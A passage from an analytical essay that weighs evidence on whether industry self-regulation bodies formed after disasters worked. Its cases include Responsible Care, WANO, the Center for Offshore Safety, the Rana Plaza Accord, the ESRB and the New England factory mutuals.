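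The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but affects the outcome in no other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give an example in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, an early draft of their 2013 study. Suppose Dow comes under political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes more attractive to Dow, and because a company joins with all its plants, a Dow plant in Louisiana enters the program for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. If plants like that one clean up faster than similar plants outside the program, the program is probably the reason.

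In the draft, members' plants did not reduce their pollution intensity (emissions relative to number of employees) compared with equivalent plants, and in several versions of the analysis their toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity rose by 7 to 9 percent. The published result is worse. Across 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. The typical plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so that increase would cancel nearly four years of progress.

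The draft also suggests that companies that found pollution hard to cut were more likely to join. The uncorrected figures had therefore made the program look worse than it was, but it still did badly after the correction.

This method could go wrong in the Dow example. The program would look more effective than it was if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, and less effective if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on their instruments, but such checks can't rule out every problem of this kind.

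King and Lenox had already suggested why joining might make a company pollute more. Membership makes good and bad companies look alike from outside, and it gives a company something to cite in its defense if it gets into trouble. A company that feels safer from critics may put less effort into cutting pollution. This is plausible, but it is less certain that joining increased pollution than that it failed to reduce it. Two teams using different methods found no sign of a reduction, although both relied on the same federal inventory, so any faults in it would affect both results.

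### Did members have fewer accidents?

Bhopal became infamous for an accident, not for routine emissions, so a program founded in response might do better at preventing accidents than at cutting emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) was the first study to check. It counted 304 workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, at 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001.

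Members had more of these accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The industry prefers a different comparison, reported in 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, in which members of the association (since renamed) are "three times safer" than chemical companies outside it. Neither figure is much evidence of the program's effect, because the companies that join already differ from those that don't. They tend to be larger, for instance, and to own larger plants.

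Finger and Gamper-Rabindran dealt with this in two ways and got very different answers. Their main method again used an instrumental variable, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law made firms install equipment to control those pollutants whether or not they joined. A firm with a high share had to clean up anyway, so it had more reason to join and gain the publicity. The method assumes that this share has no direct effect on accidents. In defense of this assumption, they point out that filtering the air leaving a plant is separate work from putting guards on machines, and that different agencies regulate the two. They estimated by this method that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

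Their second method, matching, compared each member's plant with outside plants that seemed about equally likely to be in the program, based on measured characteristics. By this method, membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the first estimate. That effect would still be worthwhile. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so preventing another 0.66 would mean the program cut their accidents by nearly 30 percent.

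The gap between the estimates probably comes from unmeasured differences between members' plants and others. Matching can only make plants comparable on the characteristics in the data. If members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data didn't capture, matching would compare them with safer plants and understate the program's effect. The instrumental-variable model is meant to account for such differences, and its results imply that they were large. By its estimate, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the program. Most of the 69 percent reduction depends on that figure, which is nearly four times the actual rate at plants outside the program.

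There are good reasons to doubt it. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is a lenient standard. The model's own predictions for members' plants, from the slides, also don't fit together:

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Predicted without the program | Predicted with it |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Only those involving process safety or breaches related to the program's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
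| Only fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Every accident in the second row also counts as a serious accident in the first, so there can't be 6.70 of them among a total of 4.31. Estimating each row separately can produce this contradiction when accidents are rare, but it makes the exact size of the predicted reductions unreliable.

The instrument may also be unreliable. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, firms with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), an appendix to a later study, used a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found that such firms were, if anything, less likely to join. An instrument is only useful if it predicts joining, and this one's relationship with joining seems to change direction between datasets.

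The same appendix gives little evidence of a lasting effect on accidents. Membership had no significant effect from 1995 to 2004 or from 1995 to 2010. For 2005 to 2010 alone there was a reduction, again significant only at the 10 percent level. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggested that the program might have helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry later caught up. Another, simpler possibility is that the early effect was smaller than the headline figure or didn't exist.

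### What outside auditors changed

The American association eventually accepted that self-assessment was not enough. In 2002 it approved a requirement for certification by independent auditors, which took effect in 2005. Members had to get their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether certification made plants safer by comparing how accident rates changed after 2005 for members and non-members. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between the two groups and of anything that affected the whole industry at once. The study covered 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect.

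This is weaker evidence against auditing than it sounds, because there were so few accidents to study. In the 2014 draft's larger sample, members' plants had 32 accidents in the ten years before certification became mandatory, or about 3.2 a year, and 23 in the six years after, or about 3.8 a year. Other plants went from 5.9 a year to 6.0. Li and colleagues' estimate of the effect in that sample is close to zero, but its margin of error includes both a cut of about half in members' accident rate and a large increase, so certification could have prevented a good many accidents without the effect showing up in these figures.

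Emissions are easier to study because every plant in the inventory reports them each year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and again found no discernible effect on average. One possible reason is that the auditors were certifying a company's management practices. If the underlying codes don't say how much pollution a company must cut, an honest auditor can certify the company even if it has cut very little.

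### A program designed to repair a reputation

It is therefore fair to say that Responsible Care "stayed weak" on pollution. There is no good evidence that it reduced members' emissions in its first decade, or that auditors had changed this by 2010. The phrase goes too far for accidents, because the program may have prevented some in its early years, although the evidence is too poor to say how many.

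No one can say whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely, either. Gunningham cites a count of 17 American accidents between 1964 and 1989 in which the chemicals released were estimated to exceed those at Bhopal in both amount and toxicity. At less than one a year nationwide, such accidents are far too rare for the methods above to detect a change. Responsible Care is a good counterexample to the claim that a disaster is sufficient for effective self-regulation if the harm is pollution, but a much less conclusive one if the harm is accidents.

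The split between pollution and accidents makes sense given what companies stood to gain. In their slides, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents is often cheap, because much of it depends on managers paying attention, and that it saves companies money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and releasing less of an unregulated chemical may earn a company nothing. A program without penalties could get companies to do what was already nearly in their interest, but probably not much more.

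King and Lenox attribute the weakness to the founders' aim of protecting the industry's reputation. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, so an agreement among them has to protect the fish. Chemical companies that pollute suffer mainly through the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. Judged by its effect on reputation, Responsible Care may have succeeded, because Barnett and King found that spillover harm grew after a major industry crisis and fell after the program began.

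Gunningham was less cynical. He thought leading companies had realized in the 1980s that they could not, in one executive's words, "advertise their way out of it", because an explosion is impossible to hide. This argument is persuasive for explosions, but much less so for slow chemical releases that neighbors can't see.

The lack of penalties also mattered. King and Lenox think self-regulation probably needs sanctions from informed outsiders, such as the NRC provided for INPO. Bhopal was shocking enough to make Canadian companies accept an obligation they had been resisting, and the Canadian association later added outside checks voluntarily. The American association chose a program that required less after the same disaster, so the lack of penalties can't be explained simply by the shock being too weak.

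### Two kinds of selection

Self-selection among chemical companies is easy to confuse with the selection of famous cases. Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, which can bias estimates of the program's effect on its members. Picking famous cases can bias the answer to whether disasters lead to good self-regulation, even if researchers measured every program perfectly.

Better data on chemical plants can help with the first problem but not the second. King and Lenox had records from thousands of facilities but still warned that their research "represents a single case".

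Responsible Care's fame had little to do with measured results. The United Nations Environment Programme gave the head of the Canadian association an award for it in 1990, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it. King and Lenox's study did not come out until that year, and the first study of accidents followed in 2013.

About two-thirds of the industry's plants stayed outside Responsible Care, so researchers could compare members with nonmembers. They can't do the same for INPO because its membership is universal. This difference may make Responsible Care look worse next to INPO than it should. If every chemical company had joined, the program's admirers could have credited it with the industry's entire fall in emissions.

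## How often does a disaster lead to an effective industry body?

Three Mile Island and Bhopal come up in discussions of self-regulation because of the bodies that followed them. A better way to find out how often disasters produce effective bodies is to start with the disasters and see what followed. Four more disasters are well documented: the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Chernobyl explosion, the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh. Each led to at least one new body or code within about three years, but nobody has shown how many accidents any of these prevented. The most encouraging evidence comes from Rana Plaza, where the companies shared control with trade unions.

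### Exxon Valdez and the oil industry's code

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Public opinion of the whole oil industry fell, and in 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, launched an environmental code called Strategies for Today's Environmental Partnership (STEP). Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counted only about seven such codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, and suspected that they served mainly to deflect regulation.

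API first wrote a set of environmental principles into its bylaws. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *API Member Companies Consider Self-Regulation on Environmental, Other Issues* (1992), API then considered requiring every member to follow a list of management practices and certify its own compliance. API seems to have eventually approved a weaker version, because P2 InfoHouse, an online library on pollution prevention, describes both the practices and the self-assessment as "recommended".

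The best evidence for STEP is API's own annual performance report, which Oil & Gas Journal's *API* (1997) summarized. Spills in American waters averaged 7.9 million gallons a year in the first half of the decade to 1995 and 2.1 million in the second half, a drop of 74 percent. The *Exxon Valdez* alone probably accounts for more than a quarter of the oil spilled in the first half. Without it, the drop would still be about 63 percent. But in 1990 Congress also passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made companies pay the full cost of removing the oil they spilled, and API's figures can't separate the effect of the code from that of the law. Nash found only a handful of published studies of any industry's code, and the ones Nash describes are about Responsible Care.

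One part of STEP clearly disappointed. The industry set up a billion-dollar company, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, and promised to fund research into better ways of cleaning up oil. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, that these promises were "soon forgotten as memories dimmed".

Exxon seems to have changed much more than its trade association did. After spending about $2.1 billion on the cleanup, it introduced a management system in 1992 that covers everything from equipment design to accident investigation. It later reported no spills from its marine vessels between 2006 and 2009. A disaster can evidently reform the company that had it without producing a strong industry body.

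API has since started another program, Energy Excellence, which requires members to report their progress on 13 elements, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering.

### Chernobyl and WANO

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse than Three Mile Island, yet nuclear operators took three years to form their own body in response. In May 1989, 150 organizations that ran plants in 31 countries signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that its aims included improving the industry's public image. Ingemar Engkvist, a later chief executive of WANO, recalled in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that Soviet plants had been under practically no international oversight, and that operators elsewhere realized they could not let any plant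 work in isolation.

WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of 15 to 20 people from other operators spends two or three weeks at a plant, compares it with the industry's best practice, and makes recommendations. Engkvist stressed that this is "not an inspection", because the team doesn't check whether the plant obeys national rules. WANO keeps the findings confidential. A WANO official argued in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that secrecy lets reviewers be "far more aggressive and forthright" about weak plants.

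INPO also keeps its findings confidential, but a regulator and an insurer support it. WANO is a voluntary association, and no world regulator can close a plant on its advice. *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (Stricker, 2012) lists 15 member obligations, such as hosting reviews and reporting accurate data, but no penalty for neglecting them.

Some members did neglect them. WANO's managing director, Felgate (2011), reported in *Post-Fukushima WANO* that 21 plants had missed the target of a review every six years, and that some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. Operators of about 30 reactors were sending in no reports of events for others to learn from. Operators also learned unevenly from one another, since 62 percent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to problems they had already shared.

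WANO's performance indicators, which include unplanned shutdowns, improved over the 20 years to 2010. They leveled off in the last five of those years, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of the industry didn't close. As with INPO, every commercial operator is a member, so these figures can't show what WANO contributed.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. WANO had reviewed every nuclear plant in the world at least once, including that one. Felgate, who asked an audience that summer whether WANO had failed, thought it had concentrated on preventing accidents and done less about limiting the damage once one began. Earlier warnings included a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and the tsunami that struck the Madras plant in India in 2004. When WANO asked its members to check their own readiness after Fukushima,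 they reported 218 gaps involving equipment that they would need in an earthquake but that was not rated to survive one. Over two decades, reviewers had missed these gaps or left them alone.

The members then agreed to reviews every four years, a wider scope and a system of grades. EPRI Journal (2017) reported that each member's chief executive by then received a confidential numerical rating after a review. So WANO adopted something like the grading that had long been central to INPO only after another disaster, 22 years after its founding. Even then, not every plant manager had learned the lesson. Felgate (2012), in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, an updated version of the talk, reported that the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its alternating-current power for 12 minutes in February 2012, and that the station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's head office.

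WANO has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors. It now collects data on about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter to try to spot a decline between visits, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. This is much more demanding than the system WANO's founders agreed to in Moscow, but it is not yet known whether the new system prevents accidents.

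### Deepwater Horizon and the Center for Offshore Safety

On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. The explosion killed 11 people, and the oil spill that followed was the largest ever in American waters. A series of serious accidents before then had not been enough to reform even BP. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and investigators found that the company had failed to apply the lessons of three earlier accidents at a plant in Scotland.

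The National Commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute modeled on INPO to supplement government regulation. It insisted that the institute be independent of API because API was the industry's main lobbyist. API had plenty of expertise and had written the industry's technical standards for decades, but safety rules cost its members money, so it regularly fought them. For years it had resisted a federal proposal to require every offshore operator to adopt a safety management system, although many of the same companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea. It had also opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped the government identify risks.

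API's lobbying role had affected its technical work too. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. Standards naturally end up this low when an association needs the consent of even its worst members. This also weakened federal regulation, because the government often turned API's standards into rules. When the well blew out, there were no meaningful federal rules on how to test the cement that was supposed to seal it.

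API rejected the criticism. Its director Erik Milito, quoted in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), accused the commission of judging a whole industry on "its review of a single incident". This is generally a fair complaint about reasoning from disasters, but the commission had other evidence. It listed 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when operators in the Gulf lost control of a well, and found that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked.

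API was already developing its own deepwater safety program when the commission reported, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. This led to the Center for Offshore Safety, which opened in 2011. A decade later, API still listed the Center among its own programs in Hart Energy's *API Energy Excellence Drives Environmental and Safety Progress*. The industry accepted the idea of a safety body but ignored the commission's main condition for making it credible.

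The Center shares lessons between companies, collects accident data, accredits auditors and certifies companies that pass an independent audit. It does not inspect rigs itself. Part of its influence comes from the state. After the spill, the government finally made safety management systems compulsory, with an audit every three years, and the federal rules in eCFR's *30 CFR Part 250 Subpart S* incorporate three of the Center's standards.

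Companies can stay out of the Center, and many do. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, credits it with strengthening members' safety management but sharply criticizes its data. Members account for 78 percent of offshore activity, but only two drilling contractors belong. Transocean, which employed nine of the 11 people who died on the *Deepwater Horizon*, is not a member. The Center's reports include only three of the 12 occupational deaths that the government recorded offshore between 2020 and 2024. Most of the omitted deaths happened on facilities run by non-members, but at least one occurred during work for a member.

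Government figures are more complete. In the *2020-2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) from BSEE, the federal offshore safety agency, injuries serious enough to keep people off work or change their duties fell from 1.60 per million hours worked in 2023 to 1.08 in 2025. (Earlier years are hard to compare because some companies included COVID cases.) But milder injuries rose over the same two years, so the rate for all recorded injuries fell by only 8 percent. The table doesn't separate the Center's members from other companies, and it starts long after the Center opened.

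The rate of ordinary injuries is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, because a company can be good at preventing falls and sprains but bad at preventing explosions. BP announced in 2009 that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, and a year later it lost control of the well.

The Center was still awarding certificates in 2025. HSE Review's *HWCG Holdings awarded for safety and environmental management system* (2025) reported one that May. The government regulator has been less stable. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE with the agency that leases offshore areas to oil companies, forming the Marine Minerals Administration.

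### Rana Plaza, the Accord and the Alliance

Rana Plaza was an eight-story building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. It collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people. According to *Multi-stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza* (2019), managers had threatened to dismiss garment workers who did not come to work that day, while other people who worked in the building stayed away.

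This is the most informative of the four cases because the same disaster led to two programs. H&M, Primark and other mostly European companies joined trade unions to create the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, founded a separate program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*. Both programs inspected factories and oversaw repairs. The main difference was that the Accord was a legally binding agreement with the unions, while the Alliance relied more on its members' voluntary commitment. About 220 brands signed the Accord, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*.

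The Accord's strongest power was to cut off a factory's customers. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that by 2018 the Accord had barred 96 factories from selling to any of its brands for failing to make required repairs. The Accord also identified 50 factories in such danger of collapse that workers had to leave until the buildings were repaired. This is closer to direct evidence of a prevented disaster than anything STEP, WANO or the Center has published.

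Repairs were slow at first. Four years after the collapse, only 79 of the 2,256 factories in the two programs had finished everything on their lists, according to *Four Years After Rana Plaza, New Research Brief Spotlights Lagging Progress*. Structural faults of the kind that destroyed Rana Plaza were among the slowest to be fixed. More than two-thirds of them remained in the Accord's factories, and two-fifths in the Alliance's. This comparison gives some reason to doubt that the Accord, the binding agreement, was clearly better, although the two programs covered different factories and may have started with different problems.

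Money was one reason for the delays. NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) pointed out that neither program firmly obliged the brands to pay for repairs. Factory owners had to comply to keep their customers, even if they couldn't afford the repairs. The Accord's brands did pay up to $500,000 a year each in membership fees and offered some factories loans or longer contracts, according to PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*.

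The Alliance ended in 2018. In its final report, it claimed that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs and that it had trained almost 1.6 million workers in fire safety (Just Style). It planned to hand its remaining work to a local monitoring organization. The Accord lasted longer. In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, a local body, took over its Bangladesh office, and it still carries out the inspections. In 2023 the brands and unions renewed their agreement and extended it to Pakistan. By September 2026 the Accord had 300 brands, more than any earlier version, buying from over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers (International Accord, 2026).

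By the end of June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories in Bangladesh and had verified that 81 percent of them were corrected, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC BSA Progress Rate Report* (2026). The Alliance's higher figure of 93 percent does not show that it did better, because the Alliance was reporting on its own work in 2018 and the Accord's brands and unions changed their method of calculation in 2026. Inspectors have also continued to look for hazards, and found 60,413 of the total after the initial inspections. The Alliance stopped in 2018, so it could not have found the more recent ones.

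The Accord probably made garment workers safer. The factories had been operating with these hazards until foreign customers sent inspectors, and most owners probably would not have fixed them as quickly without the threat of losing those customers. Some of the repairs might have happened anyway, however, and the number of hazards corrected does not measure how many lives were saved.

The Accord is a less clear example of industry self-regulation, because unions signed it and share control of it. IndustriALL, one of the two union federations involved, presents the Accord as proof that binding agreements deliver results where "voluntary codes and self-regulation do not". IndustriALL has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is real. The brands were also mostly regulating other companies' factories. Years before Rana Plaza, Nash suggested that industry codes might work best when large,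 well-known companies impose them on their trading partners, because a customer can stop buying from a supplier, while a trade association that punishes a member may lose it. The Alliance was closer to self-regulation because it had no unions as partners, but it also policed suppliers.

### Why four cases can't give a rate

| Disaster | Body or code | Main power | Best evidence | Effect on accidents | Present state |
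|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | STEP | Recommended practices | Spills fell, but the law changed too | Never measured | API now promotes another program |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | WANO | Confidential reviews and ratings | Plants improved until about 2005 | Never measured | Over 460 reactors |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Center for Offshore Safety | Certificates after outside audits | Serious injuries fell from 2023 to 2025 | Never measured | Certifying companies in 2025 |
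| Rana Plaza, 2013 | Accord (with unions) | Cutting off a factory's customers | 81% of hazards corrected | Never measured, but probably positive | 300 brands |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | Alliance | Cutting off a factory's customers | 93% of repairs done, by its own account | Never measured | Ended in 2018 |

A program whose effect was never measured may still have been effective. STEP looks weak because its practices were optional, and WANO looked weak until 2011, but either may have prevented accidents that nobody can count. Still, the table undermines the idea that a disaster reliably produces effective self-regulation, since there is good evidence of success for only one program in it, and the unions helped run that program.

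It would be wrong to conclude that disasters lead to an industry body four times out of four, or to an effective one a quarter of the time. People who write about industry bodies choose these disasters because a body followed them. The garment industry shows how much this matters. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan killed more than 250 workers, and two months later a fire at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh killed about 120. Neither fire led the brands to set up anything like the Accord at the time. Counting only Rana Plaza gives one disaster and one success, but counting all three gives a success rate of one in three. (The fires may still have made the brands readier to act when the building collapsed.)

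A fair sample would include every severe accident above some threshold, whatever happened afterwards. Researchers might take all industrial accidents since 1970 that killed at least 25 people or did at least a billion dollars of damage in today's money. Choosing these numbers before looking at the results matters more than their exact values. The threshold also has to measure harm. An accident can become famous partly because of the reforms that followed it, so a list of famous accidents would bring back the original bias.

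The nuclear industry already has something like this. Stricker's talk lists accidents since 1957, most of them rated on an international severity scale that runs up to 7. A threshold of 5 would include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 1957 accidents at Windscale in England and Mayak in the Soviet Union. (Stricker gives Windscale a 7, but the accepted rating is 5.) Lowering the threshold to 4 would add partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, Bohunice in Czechoslovakia in 1977 and Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. Few people outside the industry have heard of these, and a fair study would need to find out what the operators did after each one. It would also have to define an industry, because Windscale and Mayak made material for nuclear weapons and had no competing firms that could have formed a body.

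The researchers would then follow every case for the same period, perhaps ten years, and record whether companies founded a new body, strengthened an old one as WANO's members did after Fukushima, or did neither. Some severe accidents lead mainly to government action. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and its best-known result was a British law that made operators show that their platforms were safe. A fair sample has to include Piper Alpha, though a study that looked only for industry bodies might leave it out.

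Judging effectiveness would be the hardest part. Most of the bodies would probably be classed as "never measured", like those in the table, and the researchers would have to report them separately. Counting them all as failures would understate how often disasters lead to effective bodies, and leaving them out would bias the sample toward bodies that researchers had chosen to study. To test whether disasters make effective bodies more likely, the study would also need similarly dangerous industries that had no disaster in the same years.

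### The successes nobody hears about

Nobody has done such a study, so most people's impressions come from the successes they happen to have heard of. An invented example shows how survivorship bias can distort those impressions. Suppose that 20 of 100 industries have a disaster, and that three of those 20 form effective bodies, as do four of the other 80. Suppose also that observers hear of 90 percent of the successes that followed a disaster, because they make good stories, but only 25 percent of the other successes.

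| | Industries | Effective bodies | Success rate | Share that observers hear of | Successes they hear of, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 20 | 3 | 15% | 90% | 2.7 |
| No disaster | 80 | 4 | 5% | 25% | 1.0 |
| All | 100 | 7 | 7% | | 3.7 |

About 73 percent of the successes that observers know about (2.7 out of 3.7) came after a disaster, but only three of the seven actual successes did. The observers would be right that disasters help, because in this example an industry is three times as likely to form an effective body after one. But they would greatly exaggerate how much effective self-regulation depends on disasters. If they also hear little about the 17 industries that had a disaster and built nothing effective, they will overestimate how often a disaster leads to an effective body.

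The observers could easily make the worse mistake of concluding that disasters are necessary. Each of the four successes without a disaster has a 75 percent chance of escaping notice. If those chances are independent, there is a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) that all four do, leaving the observers with no counterexample.

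## Has effective self-regulation arisen without a disaster?

Four cases could refute the claim that effective self-regulation needs a disaster: the American video game ratings board, the insurance companies that New England mill owners formed from 1835, the product-testing organization Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and the hotel owners of Niagara Falls. The ratings board and the mill owners are reasonably good counterexamples. But neither had to prevent anything like a reactor meltdown, so a defender of the claim can still argue that it holds for catastrophic risks.

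### Two candidates that fail

UL tests products such as wires, switches and sprinklers, and lets manufacturers put its label on those that pass. Its founder, William Merrill, began as an electrical inspector for Boston's fire insurers. He urged the insurers to test new electrical equipment before it reached the public, but they refused.

The insurers who later backed Merrill did have a disaster in mind, the Great Chicago Fire of 1871. According to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019), its losses were still "seared into their minds" when they considered denying coverage to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where builders had run miles of new wiring close to flammable plaster and jute. The insurers brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring. In the summer of 1893 a fire at the fair killed twelve firemen, and the next year Merrill founded the bureau that became UL, with backing from insurers and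 some electrical manufacturers.

It is safer to drop UL from the list, because these insurers remembered a city burning down, which is about the worst thing that can happen to fire insurers. There is a case for keeping it, since the fire of 1871 came before electric lighting and investigators blamed the firemen's deaths on a badly designed smokestack. But the evidence that UL prevented fires is also thin. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, but that was one summer. By 1923 UL was issuing fifty million labels a month, which shows how popular the label was but not how many fires it prevented.

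The Niagara hotel owners don't qualify as an example of effective self-regulation because we lack evidence that they protected the scenery. *Institutions, intergroup competition, and the evolution of hotel populations around Niagara Falls* (Ingram and Inman, 1996) analyzed how often hotels opened and closed. Governments also did much of the work of protecting the scenery. New York passed a law in 1883 to establish a state park at the falls, according to Niagara Falls State Park's *The Fight to Preserve Niagara*, and the Canadian side became a public park too.

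The study is still useful for what it found about motives. Hotels on each side of the falls cooperated more because they had rivals on the other side. Competing firms may need something to push them together, but it doesn't have to be an accident. (The rivals gained as well. To the researchers' surprise, the institutions helped hotels on both sides, whichever side had created them.)

### Keeping violent games from children

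American game publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games. Nobody had died, and no company had collapsed. The board gives each game an age rating, and an M means the game may be suitable only for people aged 17 and over. Shops decide whether to enforce the ratings.

The evidence on outcomes is unusually good because the government collected it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, repeatedly sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to try to buy games and films meant for older people. The table shows how many succeeded. The 2000 figures come from the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*, and the 2008 figure from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*.

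| Survey | Could buy an M-rated game | Could buy an R-rated film on video or DVD |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 84% | 81% |
| 2003 | 69% | |
| 2005 | 42% | |
| 2008 | 20% | |
| 2010 | 13% | 38% |
| 2012 | 13% | 30% |

The first row reflects badly on the ESRB, because six years after it opened, five out of six teenagers could still buy games it had rated as unsuitable for them. The improvement came only after the FTC began publishing results, and while many lawmakers were pushing to ban such sales, as the Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported in 2006. So it is reasonable to ask whether the industry's own efforts contributed anything.

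They probably did. The FTC was also checking on R-rated films, and sales of those to teenagers fell by 51 percentage points between 2000 and 2012, compared with 71 points for games. The gap was wider at Target, a large retail chain. In 2012 none of the 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game there succeeded, but 51 percent of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD did. If Target had just become more careful about children in general, the two figures should have been closer. Games, unlike films, had the ESRB's retail council, whose members agreed to undercover audits twice a year, according to the FTC (2009). Lawmakers' interest in games could also explain part of the gap.

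These surveys covered physical shops but not downloads, as Digital Trends pointed out. The 2012 survey also visited only national and regional chains, and in 2005 local and regional sellers had sold M-rated games to 63 percent of the teenagers, compared with 35 percent at national sellers. Researchers also disagree about how much violent games harm children. But the system was meant to stop children from buying these games without a parent, and by 2012 it mostly did in the big chains. The ESRB is therefore an effective body with no founding disaster, if one accepts that it needed a federal agency to measure the results.

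### Mill owners who insured one another

Zachariah Allen protected his Rhode Island woolen mill with a rotary fire pump, thick timbers that burned slowly, and a fire wall around the picker room, where textile mill fires often started, according to a profile, *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. His insurer refused to lower the premium. According to Hagley, a museum and library of business history, premiums were rising for all mill owners in 1835, regardless of their fire records. That year Allen and some like-minded owners started a mutual insurance company, owned by the mills it insured. They objected to the price of insurance, and neither account mentions a fire that prompted them to act.

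This was a fairly pure form of self-regulation. The company accepted only well-protected mills, inspected them, and could refuse to insure an owner who let standards slip. Other mill owners copied the idea, and the companies became known as the factory mutuals. Members had a strong reason to care about one another's mills because they had to contribute more money if losses exceeded premiums.

*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) is the fullest account, covering fifty years of the Boston mutual, which Atkinson had run since 1878. The company's first policies, in 1850 and 1851, brought in about $33,000 in premiums. It would insure a single property for up to $30,000, so one bad fire could have used up nearly all of that money. Yet in half a century none of the associated mutuals had to ask its members for extra money.

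That record is impressive, but it is a poor measure of how well the mutuals prevented fires. They survived the great fires of Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872, which ruined many ordinary insurers, largely because they insured mills and not city blocks. They also chose their members, and in his first two years Atkinson canceled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not meet a proper standard. One badly built mill burned soon after the mutuals dropped it, so their loss record leaves out a fire they did not prevent.

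The mutuals' work on particular causes of fire is better evidence. *Factory Mutual Fire Insurance* (Atkinson, 1900), a reprinted chapter of the same book, describes how they tabulated the causes of past fires and found that broken lanterns had started many of them. They examined the lanterns used in the mills and could not find a safe one. It took five years to develop a safe lantern at a reasonable price, and after that they had no sizable loss that they could reasonably blame on a lantern.

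The next hazard was machine oil. One sample lost 24 percent to evaporation in ten hours at a temperature heavy bearings often reached, which explained how a fire could jump across a weaving room. Atkinson told the makers that the mutuals would warn all their members against such oils. The makers threatened to sue, and Atkinson urged them to go ahead because a trial would publicize the facts. A year later he wanted some of the dangerous oil for an experiment and found that nobody sold it any more.

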